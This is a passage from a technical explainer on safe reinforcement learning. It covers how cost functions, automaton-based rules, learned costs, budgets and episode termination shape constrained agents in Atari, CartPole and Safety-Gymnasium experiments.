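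A permanent violation suits Goodall and Belardinelli, who want to limit the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. In their notation, $L(s)$ is the set of labels that apply in state $s$, such as "bomb", and $\Delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. The automaton's state $q$ and the cost are

$$q_{t+1} = \Delta\big(q_t,\, L(s_{t+1})\big), \qquad c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_{t+1} \text{ is a violating state} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

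If we treat the pair $(s, q)$ as the state, the cost again depends on a single transition, and the definition of a CMDP applies. However, an automaton with 31 states can make the state space of a small grid world 31 times larger.

MASA automates most of this. Its *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* page explains that the designer writes a labelling function and a rule, and the library runs the automaton over the labels. MASA's *Cost Function as a DFA* page warns that every call to the resulting cost function advances the automaton, so calling it once for training and again for logging would make the automaton read each step twice. A separate `cost()` function computes the value without advancing the automaton.

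A wrapper of this kind changes the observation but not the dynamics or the reward. The unconstrained baseline should receive the same extra input. Otherwise, a difference between it and the constrained agent could come from the added memory instead of the constraint.

The automaton also indicates how close the agent is to a violation, which helps with costs that stay at zero until the event happens. Quint and colleagues estimate the average number of steps from each automaton state to the next violation, and convert it to a danger score:

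$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\text{expected steps to a violation} \,/\, \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the episode length divided by the budget, or 40 steps for a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 25. A state that is typically 40 steps from a violation scores 0.5, and one that is 120 steps away scores 0.125. Increases in the score add to the agent's cost, and decreases subtract from it. Without discounting, these changes largely cancel over an episode, so the total cost still mainly reflects the number of violations.

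*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) derives the constraint from the task. It uses an automaton to track progress on the task and treats a state as unsafe if the agent can no longer finish from there. A hole in Frozen Lake would qualify, but so would an otherwise harmless mistake that made the task impossible.

### Results on three Atari games

Quint and colleagues tested their method on Atari games with DQN, a standard algorithm for learning to play from the screen. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and evaluated it for 100,000. They gave the agent a fixed penalty for each violation, chosen separately for each rule, and set no violation budget.

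They also tried blocking forbidden actions. Before each move, the program checks whether the agent's preferred action would put the automaton in a violating state, and if so it tries the next best action. This works because their rules always leave at least one permitted action.

Three of the rules show different patterns. The violations are per 100 steps, and the last column is for agents with blocking during both training and evaluation, which had no violations:

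| Game and rule | Violations, unconstrained | Violations, penalty | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, penalty | Reward, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle near ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 272 | 315 | 218 |
| Seaquest, no dithering | 1.61 | 0.081 | 2,250 | 1,609 | 2,285 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 605 | 629 | 614 |

**In Breakout, the penalty reduced violations and the reward rose.** The agent breaks this rule if, for three steps in a row, the paddle is more than 10 pixels to one side of the ball and the agent doesn't move toward it. Staying near the ball is also how to win, so the rule is more like advice on how to play than a safety requirement. The gain of 43 points is about one standard deviation of the unconstrained agent's reward and may be partly chance. Strict enforcement cut the reward to 218. Quint and colleagues concluded that 10 pixels was too restrictive.

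In Seaquest, the penalty removed 95% of violations, and the reward fell by about 29%. The loss probably came from training with a penalty, because the rule itself doesn't seem to require a lower reward. The agent with blocked actions never dithered and still scored 2,285, slightly more than the unconstrained agent, whose reward varied widely (standard deviation 648).

In Space Invaders, the rule requires the player to dodge when an enemy bullet comes within about 12 pixels. The unconstrained agent never broke this rule during evaluation, so a constrained agent with no violations is no evidence that the method makes agents safer. A count of zero can also mean that the image-processing code failed to find the bullets. Forcing a violation would show whether the code detects them. Rewards still differed considerably. When Quint and colleagues blocked actions only during training, the agent scored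 734, although it had no more violations to avoid at evaluation than the others.

Even the Seaquest rule has little to do with danger, since a submarine that moves back and forth harms nobody.

In Safety Gym, the researchers used PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 and divided the distance to the nearest hazard into ten levels for the automaton. They report that an agent augmented with the automaton's state beat the ordinary version in 6 of 12 tasks, based on the cost accumulated over the whole of training. At the end of training, the augmented agent had both a higher return and fewer violations in only 4 tasks.

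### Forty-three safety rules for Atari

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote a much larger set of rules, 43 in all, for about 30 games. They had hoped to define the rules from the console's memory but found it too difficult to interpret. They used three other sources:

- **The life counter.** A state is unsafe if the player has just lost a life.
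- **The reward.** In Boxing, the opponent wins by a knockout after landing 100 punches, each of which costs the player a point. The code adds up the negative rewards and reports a violation at −100, so this rule needs memory too.
- **The screen.** In Assault, a gun overheats if the player fires too often. The game punishes this in the same way as any other death, so the code has to examine the colored heat bar on the screen. This approach took the most work and was the most prone to mistakes.

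They then tested seven agents, trained with five algorithms, from 30 starting positions per game. An agent satisfied a rule only if it followed the rule in all 30 runs. This happened in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, or 24%. Of the rules, 24 were broken at least once by every agent, and only 4 were satisfied by all seven.

A player must follow three of those four rules to score even 10% of the human level, so the agents had learned them. By contrast, all the agents overheated the gun in Assault, although a player can always prevent this by not firing. Agents that earned more reward were safer on average (the correlation between reward and the share of safe runs was 0.69), but no algorithm was safe in even half of the runs.

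These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as unsafe, which they call "highly subjective". For example, one rule in Bowling treats any failure to score a strike as a violation, so breaking it shows that the agent plays imperfectly.

Another rule in Bowling forbids missing all the pins. This event is delayed but doesn't depend on history. The code can recognize a miss when it happens, without an automaton, but the throw that caused it may have been hundreds of frames earlier. This makes it hard for the agent to learn which action to change, even though the cost is well defined.

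This delay limits the shield that Giacobbe and colleagues propose, which uses the game emulator to look a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead unavoidably to a violation. With five steps of lookahead and no retraining, two agents satisfied every rule whose violations result from very recent actions. But with 18 possible actions, there can be nearly 1.9 million five-step sequences, and the number grows exponentially with each added step, so looking hundreds of frames ahead in Bowling is infeasible.

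### Events the agent cannot observe

In simulation, a wrapper can compute the cost from information that the agent doesn't have. The cost is then correct, but the agent may be unable to avoid it.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through either of two corridors, and in each episode a person is standing in one of them at random. The cost is 1 if the robot enters the occupied corridor. A robot that can detect the person always takes the empty corridor and reaches the goal at no cost. A robot that can't detect the person has an expected cost of 0.5 per attempt. Under a budget of 0.1, it can attempt the trip in only 20% of episodes. Its reward is low because it lacks a sensor, so a better algorithm would not help.

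The designer can add the hidden variable to the observation, as with the position limits for MuJoCo robots. This is reasonable if the real robot would have the same information. Otherwise, the benchmark becomes easier than the problem it is meant to represent.

Often the agent can work out the hidden variable from what it saw earlier. An Atari agent usually sees only the screen and not the console's memory, so Giacobbe and colleagues describe Atari games as partially observable, meaning that the best action can depend on past observations as well as the current one. The entire sequence of past screens and actions can in principle serve as the state, but researchers often use a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

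Goodall and Belardinelli tested this in Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One rule requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The rule's automaton needs 31 states, mostly to count the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli didn't give the agent that count. They instead trained DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a recurrent model of the game, to predict the automaton's cost from the screens. The earlier *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) also added a cost predictor to a learned model of Atari games.

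Across five training runs, their method kept violations low and earned more reward than two other safe RL methods built on the same kind of model. The guarantees they prove for small environments carry over only if the learned model is accurate enough. With a recurrent network, the designer doesn't have to expose the automaton's state, but nothing ensures that the network counts to 30 correctly.

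Their other Seaquest rule forbids running out of oxygen, being hit by an enemy, and surfacing without a diver. It is a weaker test because it comes close to describing good play, and the agent trained on reward alone also had few violations.

### Costs learned from labels

Sometimes nobody can write a rule that identifies the unsafe event. A person can recognize an aggressive lane change by a self-driving car, but a formula for one would have to cover speeds, distances and the behavior of every nearby driver. Several methods instead learn a cost from people's judgments. Each method has a characteristic error, which makes the agent too cautious with some methods and unsafe with others.

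Chirra and colleagues' method learns a binary cost. It divides an episode into segments, and an evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Each step gets its segment's label. The method then marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Labelling whole segments can make safe places look dangerous. Suppose a robot passes through a harmless hallway in 100 segments, and in 60 of them it later hits something. The hallway appears in more unsafe segments than safe ones, so its learned cost is 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the only errors are safe states marked as unsafe. A policy that meets the budget under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost, but it may be more cautious than necessary. The error is guaranteed to disappear only if the evaluator labels every step separately.

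The hardest tasks, in which a robot touches small obstacles only briefly, used single-step labels. In the Goal task with a simple robot called Point, the agent had a reward of 24.65, compared with 26.16 for the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The agent's cost was 35.1, within the budget of 40. In the Car Circle task, where each label covered a whole episode, the agent's reward was 9.37, compared with 14.34 for PPO-Lagrangian.

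Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost learned with the Point robot to train a four-legged robot on the same task. The four-legged robot's cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost, and its reward was somewhat lower. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a separate cost function can be reused. The reuse worked because the learned cost's inputs described only the surroundings, not the robot's body.

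#### Learning the budget as well

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that the budget is unknown too. The only data are recordings of behavior, each labeled safe or unsafe. The model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that the whole recording is safe. For example, scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.45. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its score, so a step that doesn't change the probability has zero cost. The paper sets the constraint so that at least 90% of episodes should be safe.

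In Low and Kumar's experiments, a script labeled a recording unsafe if it contained more than 25 unsafe steps. The learned cost typically peaked around the step that took the total past 25, so it resembles a penalty for exceeding the limit more than a count of unsafe events. Because such a cost depends on history, the model also produces a compact summary of the past, which Low and Kumar add to the agent's observation. The summary serves the same purpose as an automaton's state, but the model has to learn it.

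On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the agents' average true cost was between 11 and 24, within the budget of 25. This took about 2,700 to 5,800 labeled recordings per task. The agents were sometimes slower than necessary. On Half Cheetah, for example, they earned a reward of 2,372, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 3,008.

A simpler model that learned an ordinary cost and a budget did much worse. It exceeded the true budget on five of the eight tasks, with an average cost of 284 on Hopper. Low and Kumar suggest that the labels don't determine the cost and the budget separately, since adding the same amount to the budget and to every recording's total cost doesn't change any predictions.

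They also tested the method of Chirra and colleagues, and its errors did not always favor safety. Its average cost was 1.6 on one task but 33.8 on another, with large differences between training runs. The proof that it overestimates costs assumes enough feedback about every state, which a real experiment may not have.

#### Correct rankings with the wrong average

People often find it easier to compare two episodes than to judge one. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If two episodes have learned costs $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$, the model's probability that a person considers the first one safer is

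$$P(1 \text{ safer than } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C_2 - \hat C_1)}}.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows why learning costs from comparisons between episodes is risky when the constraint is on average cost. The comparisons show which episodes are worse but give little information about how much worse. Suppose nine episodes each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, over a budget of 20. If the model learns a cost of 50 for the tenth episode and the correct cost for the rest, it still ranks all ten correctly and classifies the tenth as unsafe. But the learned average is 14, so the agent appears to be within its budget.

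This matters because accidents often come in clusters. A robot that has hit one obstacle may be stuck among several, so a few episodes can have very high costs. Li and colleagues correct for this by combining comparisons with safe or unsafe labels, and training the model to put every unsafe episode's cost well above the limit instead of just over it. They compared their method with a standard Bradley–Terry cost and with the method of Chirra and colleagues. Each cell gives the true cost followed by the reward:

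| Task and budget | True cost known | Li and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

Agents trained with the Bradley–Terry cost exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%. The binary cost made agents too cautious, and on the Button task the agent almost entirely stopped pursuing the goal. Chirra and colleagues got much better results on the Goal task with a label for every step, so the length of the labeled segments may explain much of the poor performance.

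The correction has its own setting, the margin above the limit. On Goal and Push, a margin of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues could see this because they knew the true costs, which a designer who needs a learned cost does not know.

#### What the labels have to contain

These methods assume that people's judgments are about safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier approaches need data in which task performance and safety are already separated, and considers preferences that mix the two in unknown proportions. If people prefer the faster of two safe drivers, a cost learned from their choices may treat slow driving as dangerous.

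Inverse constrained RL learns a cost from demonstrations instead of labels. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding a cost that is low for an expert's behavior and high for other behavior. The method suits rules that experts follow but can't explain, though it can also assign a cost to harmless actions that the experts happened not to take.

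The evidence that learned costs work comes mainly from experiments where someone had already written the rule. Chirra and colleagues generated their labels with scripts that used the true cost, as did Low and Kumar, and Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors. The experiments show that an algorithm can recover a known rule from perfect labels, but not how well it would recover an unwritten rule from the labels of people who disagree or get tired.

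A learned cost can also become less accurate as the agent improves, because the agent starts to behave in ways the labeled data don't cover. When Li and colleagues trained their cost model once and left it unchanged, the agents' true costs were 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over budget. Labeling a few new episodes during training lowered these costs to 18.5 and 34.9. The program compares the share of these episodes that people label unsafe with the share the model predicts, and adjusts the margin if they differ. A designer can make the same comparison on the finished agent without knowing the true cost.

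## Choosing the budget and handling the end of an episode

Once a cost function marks the right steps as unsafe, the designer must choose the budget $d$. A budget of 25 can be strict, loose or impossible to exceed, depending on how long episodes last and whether an unsafe event ends them.

### What the total measures

If unsafe events don't end the episode, the expected total of a binary cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe on average. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses a limit of 5 in one task with episodes of at most 50 steps, which allows an average of 10% if episodes run to full length.

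The average number of unsafe steps per episode doesn't determine how those steps are spread across episodes. An agent meets a budget of 25 if every episode has 25 unsafe steps, but also if 39 episodes out of 40 have none and the other is unsafe on all 1,000 steps.

The total also counts steps, which may differ from the number of events. A robot that leans against one obstacle for 25 steps has the same cost as a robot that hits 25 obstacles for one step each. To count collisions, a designer can return a cost of 1 only on the first step of each contact, but the environment must then record whether the robot was already touching something.

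If the first violation ends the episode, as in Frozen Lake, the expected total is the probability of a violation. Any budget of 1 or more, such as 25, then has no effect, because the total can't exceed 1. A budget of 0.1 means at most 10% of episodes may end in a violation.

If costs are discounted, the budget no longer corresponds directly to a number of unsafe steps or a probability of violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is unsafe on all 1,000 steps has a discounted total of just under 100, so a budget of 25 is a quarter of the maximum instead of a fortieth. Later costs also count for less, so an agent that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 still has a discounted total slightly below 25. If a violation ends the episode, one on the 100th step counts as only 0.37, so an agent can reduce its discounted cost by delaying a violation without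 preventing it. A designer who chooses the budget as a number of steps or a probability should therefore check that the algorithm compares the budget with the undiscounted total.

### CartPole, where the constraint is redundant

CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. According to MASA's *Cartpole* page, the state is stable while the pole is within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the center. Each step gives a reward of 1. Leaving the stable region has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The environment has no built-in time limit, but the example code adds a 500-step limit and sets the budget to 0.

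Suppose an agent fails on step 100 in 10% of episodes and balances the pole for all 500 steps in the rest. Then

$$J_r = 0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 100 = 460, \qquad J_c = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

Each step simulates 0.02 seconds, so the average episode lasts 9.2 seconds, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would fail about 39 times per hour of balancing. Even with a budget of 0.001, it could fail about once every three hours. A budget this small is also hard to check. If an agent has no failures in 128 test episodes, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.023. Ruling out a rate above 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

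The constraint in this environment is not binding. The return is the number of steps before the episode ends, so the agent reaches the maximum of 500 only by balancing until the time limit. Any policy with a return of 500 has a cost of 0, unless it fails on the last step. An agent that maximizes reward therefore meets every budget, including 0.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call a constraint "loose" if it doesn't change the optimal policy and "tight" if it does. They class the falls that end episodes in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid as loose constraints. Ending an episode at a fall is still useful because the agent wastes no time on states that an optimal policy would never reach.

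Reward and cost can rank agents differently when the agents haven't mastered the task. Suppose a second CartPole agent fails on step 450 in half of its episodes. Its average return is 475, higher than the first agent's 460, but it is five times as likely to fail. A constraint could affect which agent a designer prefers, but with enough training, an ordinary algorithm and a safe RL algorithm should both learn to balance without failing. The MASA version of CartPole is therefore useful for checking that software handles costs correctly, but it is a weak test of safe RL algorithms.

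### Making the task and the constraint conflict

A designer can make the constraint matter by changing the task. The collection *gym safety* includes CartSafe-v0, a modified CartPole where the agent must swing the pole up. CartSafe-v0 returns a separate constraint cost in `info`, and the agent must keep the total below a threshold. Swinging the pole up requires moving the cart, so a limit on the cart's movement can conflict with the task.

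For example, a designer could start the pole hanging down, with a reward of 1 for each step it is upright and a cost of 1 for each step the cart is outside the central part of the track. Suppose an agent that uses the whole track gets the pole upright after 100 steps, 40 of them outside the central part. An agent that stays in the center needs 200 steps. If both then hold the pole up until step 500, their returns are 400 and 300, and their costs are 40 and 0.

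A budget of 40 or more has no effect in this task, but a budget of 10 constrains the policy. If these are the only two behaviors available, the best policy under a budget of 10 uses the whole track in a quarter of episodes and earns an average return of 325.

The episode has to continue after a violation for this to work. If leaving the central part ended the episode, the agent would lose all its later reward. It would then learn to stay in the center from the reward alone, and the constraint would be redundant again.

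### How a fall can hide speeding

Termination can also make an unsafe agent appear safe. Suppose a hopping robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, the budget is 25 per episode, and the episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that exceeds the limit on every step and falls on the 25th has a cost of 25, so it meets the budget. A robot that hops for 1,000 steps and exceeds the limit on 26 of them (2.6%) goes over the budget.

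The reward usually discourages falling, since falling ends the episode and a longer episode earns more. But the Lagrangian method can reverse this incentive. If each step of speeding earns a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and the multiplier is 4, every step lowers the agent's score by 1. Falling is then better than continuing to speed. Hopping slowly would be better still, but the agent has to learn how.

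Turning off termination does not solve the problem, because a robot lying on the ground isn't speeding and its cost stays at 25 for the rest of the episode. A more direct solution is to treat a fall as a second unsafe event with its own cost and budget. For example, the designer could allow 25 steps of speeding per episode and falls in at most 5% of episodes.

Another option is to limit the share of unsafe steps instead of their number. The designer subtracts 0.025 from the cost on every step and sets the budget to 0:

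$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t (c_t - 0.025)\Big] \le 0.$$

In episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, this is the same as a budget of 25. The robot that falls after 25 steps of speeding now has a total of $25 \times 0.975$, or about 24.4, far over the new budget. However, safe steps now have a negative cost, and some algorithms assume costs are never negative. A designer who keeps the original constraint can still reveal the problem by reporting the average episode length next to the cost.

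### Measuring long runs of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues propose a metric that also takes episode length into account. For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of training episodes, then average over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\Big],$$

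where $D$ is a batch, $m_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$, and $\ell_\tau$ is that episode's length. EMCC stands for "expected maximum consecutive cost steps".

They illustrate it with two paths that have similar total costs but whose longest runs of unsafe steps are 8 and 3. In a 50-step episode, these would score 0.16 and 0.06. The robot that speeds for 25 steps and then falls would score 1, the highest possible value.

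The metric is useful when a long violation is worse than several short ones, as with a motor that overheats. For collisions, 25 separate impacts may be worse than one long contact, so the more dangerous agent could get the lower score. If the first violation ends the episode, no run of violations lasts longer than one step, so the score depends only on how soon the violation happens.

On the hardest level of a simple navigation task, CPO and another safe RL algorithm, WCSAC, were both unsafe on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC scored 0.50, which means WCSAC's violations were much longer relative to its episodes. The overall rate doesn't show this difference.

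Eckel and colleagues also tested Safety-Gymnasium's Hopper task with a speed limit, their only task in which episodes can end early. They compared TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian algorithm, with SAC-LB, which replaces the multiplier with a penalty called a log barrier. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost per episode, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB, so they concluded that SAC-LB explored more safely in this period.

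This comparison is weaker than it looks because TRPO-Lagrangian's batches contained ten episodes and SAC-LB's contained one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. The order was also reversed in the last third of training, when TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 and SAC-LB scored 0.90. Over all of training, 17% of TRPO-Lagrangian's steps were unsafe, compared with 73% of SAC-LB's.

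An agent can have a low score and still exceed its budget. In three levels of the navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the unsafe area by the shortest route. Its scores late in training were among the lowest, at about 0.2, but its final cost was at least 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metric together with the total cost.

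### Ending the episode when the budget runs out

Some methods use termination to enforce the budget. Sun and colleagues convert a CMDP into what they call an early-terminated MDP. The environment keeps a running total $b_t$ of the cost. When the total exceeds the budget, the agent moves to a state it can't leave and receives a fixed reward $r_e$ on every remaining step:

$$r'_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } b_t \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > d. \end{cases}$$

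The new problem has no separate constraint, so an ordinary RL algorithm can train on it. Sun and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is the same as in the original problem if the dynamics are deterministic and $r_e$ is low enough.

Without the condition on $r_e$, ending the episode when the agent breaks the constraint can encourage violations instead of preventing them. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is 13 steps away. If $r_e$ is 0, an agent that breaks the constraint immediately has a return of about −1, while one that walks to the goal has a return of −13.

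The result also depends on applying the budget to each episode separately. In the earlier one-step example, the best policy always picks slow, both with a low $r_e$ and under Jiang and colleagues' penalty on episodes that go over budget.

Ending episodes early saves training time, because the agent collects no data after a violation. For a simplified case with deterministic dynamics, Sun and colleagues compare the reward that algorithms lose while learning. If half of 1,000 states are unsafe and the agent can't return from them, early termination roughly halves the worst-case loss.

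The disadvantage is that the agent sees less of the environment. In a maze with lava, episodes ended so often that an agent moving at random visited only a small area around its start. Sun and colleagues use a recurrent network to help the policy generalize to places it has rarely seen. They also simplify tasks with a positive budget by ending the episode at the first violation. This avoids tracking the remaining budget, but it can make a task impossible if every solution involves some cost.

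Early termination also affects how to read published results. In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compare many algorithms with a target cost of 25. They explain in a footnote that some early-terminated algorithms have costs of exactly 25.00 because the episode stops at the limit. If no episode can exceed 25, an average of exactly 25.00 means that every test episode reached the limit.

Such a result does not show that the agent learned to stay within its budget. In the same comparison, an ordinary PPO agent had an average cost of 958 on the Ant task with a speed limit. If its episodes had ended at the 25th unsafe step, it could have had a cost of 25.00 without any safety training. Its reward and episode length would have been much lower, so readers need those figures to interpret the cost.

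The early-terminated agents appear to have learned something. The PPO version earned a reward of 2,802 on the Ant task, compared with 3,262 for PPO-Lagrangian, whose average cost was 12.

### Limits on averages, episodes and steps

A budget on the average total cost is one way to write a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. With a binary cost and no discounting, these reduce to the five in the table below.

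To see how they differ, consider a policy that is perfectly safe in 99% of episodes and unsafe from step 101 to step 150 in the other 1%. The last column gives the lowest limit this policy would meet:

| What the constraint limits | Formula | Lowest limit met |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe steps | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | 0.5 |
| Probability of any violation in an episode | $P(\text{some } c_t = 1) \le d$ | 0.01 |
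| Probability of a violation at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | 0.01 on steps 101–150, otherwise 0 |
| Number of unsafe steps in every episode | $P(\sum_t c_t \le d) = 1$ | 50 |
| Cost of every step in every episode | $P(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | 1 on steps 101–150, otherwise 0 |

The last two constraints are "almost sure", meaning that they must hold with probability 1.

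**From an average to a probability.** The probability that at least one step is unsafe can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, so

$$P(\text{some } c_t = 1) \;\le\; \sum_t P(c_t = 1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

A policy that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps therefore has at most a 1% chance of a violation. The reverse isn't true, because the policy in the table has a 1% chance of a violation but averages 0.5 unsafe steps, which exceeds a budget of 0.01 on the average. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation.

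A designer can get the exact probability of a violation in an episode by counting only the first one. The total cost is then 0 or 1, as it is when a violation ends the episode, but the episode can continue. The cost of a step depends on whether a violation has already happened, so the agent's observation should include a flag for this.

**From a total to individual steps.** Let $\eta_t$ be the budget left before step $t$:

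$$\eta_t = d - \sum_{k<t} c_k.$$

Because costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ if and only if the cost of each step is at most $\eta_t$. A limit on the number of unsafe steps in every episode is therefore equivalent to a limit on the cost of each step that tightens as the agent uses up its budget.

Wachi and colleagues convert a limit on the average total in the same way, using the expected value of $\eta_t$ as the limit for each step. This is correct but less useful in practice, because the expected remaining budget depends on the policy, so the designer can't write down the step limits before training.

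Limiting every episode to 25 unsafe steps is stricter than limiting the average to 25, because a policy that averages 25 may exceed it in many episodes. The two limits are equivalent when set to 0, because if the average number of unsafe steps is 0, the probability that an episode contains one is also 0. All five constraints are then the same.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *SAUTE RL*, use the remaining budget to train agents that respect a limit in every episode. Their example is landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be good enough. A wrapper adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the observation and updates it after each step:

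$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Once $z_t$ is negative, the wrapper replaces the normal reward with a large penalty. The policy can take risks while it has budget left and become more careful as the budget runs out. Since $d$ is the starting value of $z$, Sootla and colleagues can vary $d$ during training to obtain one policy that works for many budgets.

Discounting also makes the remaining budget grow during safe steps, because the formula divides by $\gamma$. With a budget of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can commit one violation at the start, or two after 69 safe steps, without exceeding the budget. A designer who wants to allow a fixed number of violations should set $\gamma$ to 1 in this formula.

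The wrapper changes the reward as well as the observation, so it belongs to the training method, not the benchmark. The unconstrained baseline should still receive the original reward.

Limiting the cost of every episode, rather than the average, can greatly reduce reward. Ji and colleagues compared the two in a navigation task with a simple robot and a target cost of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian, which limits the average, earned a reward of 18.5 at a cost of 23.0. TRPO with the remaining-budget method, which limits each episode, earned only 1.0 at a cost of 7.5. Part of this loss is probably due to poor training, since the agent left most of its budget unused.

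The choice should depend on the application. An average suits motor wear, because heavy use in one episode and light use in the next balance out. A probability suits an event that ruins an episode however long it lasts. Wachi and colleagues add that the requirement may also apply during training if the agent learns on a real machine. Methods that guarantee safety during training typically use almost-sure limits on every step, while algorithms in popular software libraries mostly handle totals.

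### When the budget is zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that many safety problems should have a budget of 0. They accept positive budgets for things like battery use and wear, but not for catastrophic failures. In their view, choosing a limit such as 25 confuses the requirement with a setting that researchers tune to help the algorithm.

To measure success under this stricter requirement, they report two figures in addition to reward and cost. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. The safe reward is the average return over all episodes, with the return set to 0 for any episode that has a violation.

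They trained their algorithm, SB-TRPO, and ten others with a budget of 0 on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each algorithm had 20 million training steps and five independent runs. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the hardest level of the Goal task:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
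| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO has the highest safe reward of any algorithm that avoids violations in at least half of its episodes. CPO is safer but moves away from its goals more than toward them. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would be within the usual budget of 25, even though about a third of its episodes contain a violation.

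Two agents can rank in opposite orders on cost and safety probability. On the Swimmer task with a speed limit, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 and no violations in 98% of episodes. P3O had a lower average cost, 0.22, but no violations in only 88% of episodes. Dividing the cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives roughly 40 unsafe steps per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and about 2 for P3O. Which agent is safer depends on whether the designer cares more about how many episodes have violations or how long those violations last.

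A budget of 0 causes a problem for Lagrangian methods. The cost is never negative, so it can't be under budget, and the multiplier can only rise or stay the same. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The agent may remain unsafe if that value is too low, or overly cautious if it is too high.

A designer might respond by allowing a small positive budget to aid training, even when the real requirement is zero. Wagner and colleagues tested this by retraining the other algorithms with a limit of 15. On the speed-limit tasks and the Circle task, the agents used the allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

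A budget of 0 is still the wrong choice if every way of doing the task carries some risk, as in Frozen Lake. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability of failure, which rules out SB-TRPO because it doesn't support arbitrary positive limits. If the application doesn't have a set limit, the designer can train agents under several budgets and report the reward they earn under each.

Setting the budget to 0 doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will meet it. Violations remained in the AutoCost experiments, and Wagner and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They attribute this partly to rare costs and noise in the training data, and they recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

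## Testing whether the converted environment is a valid benchmark

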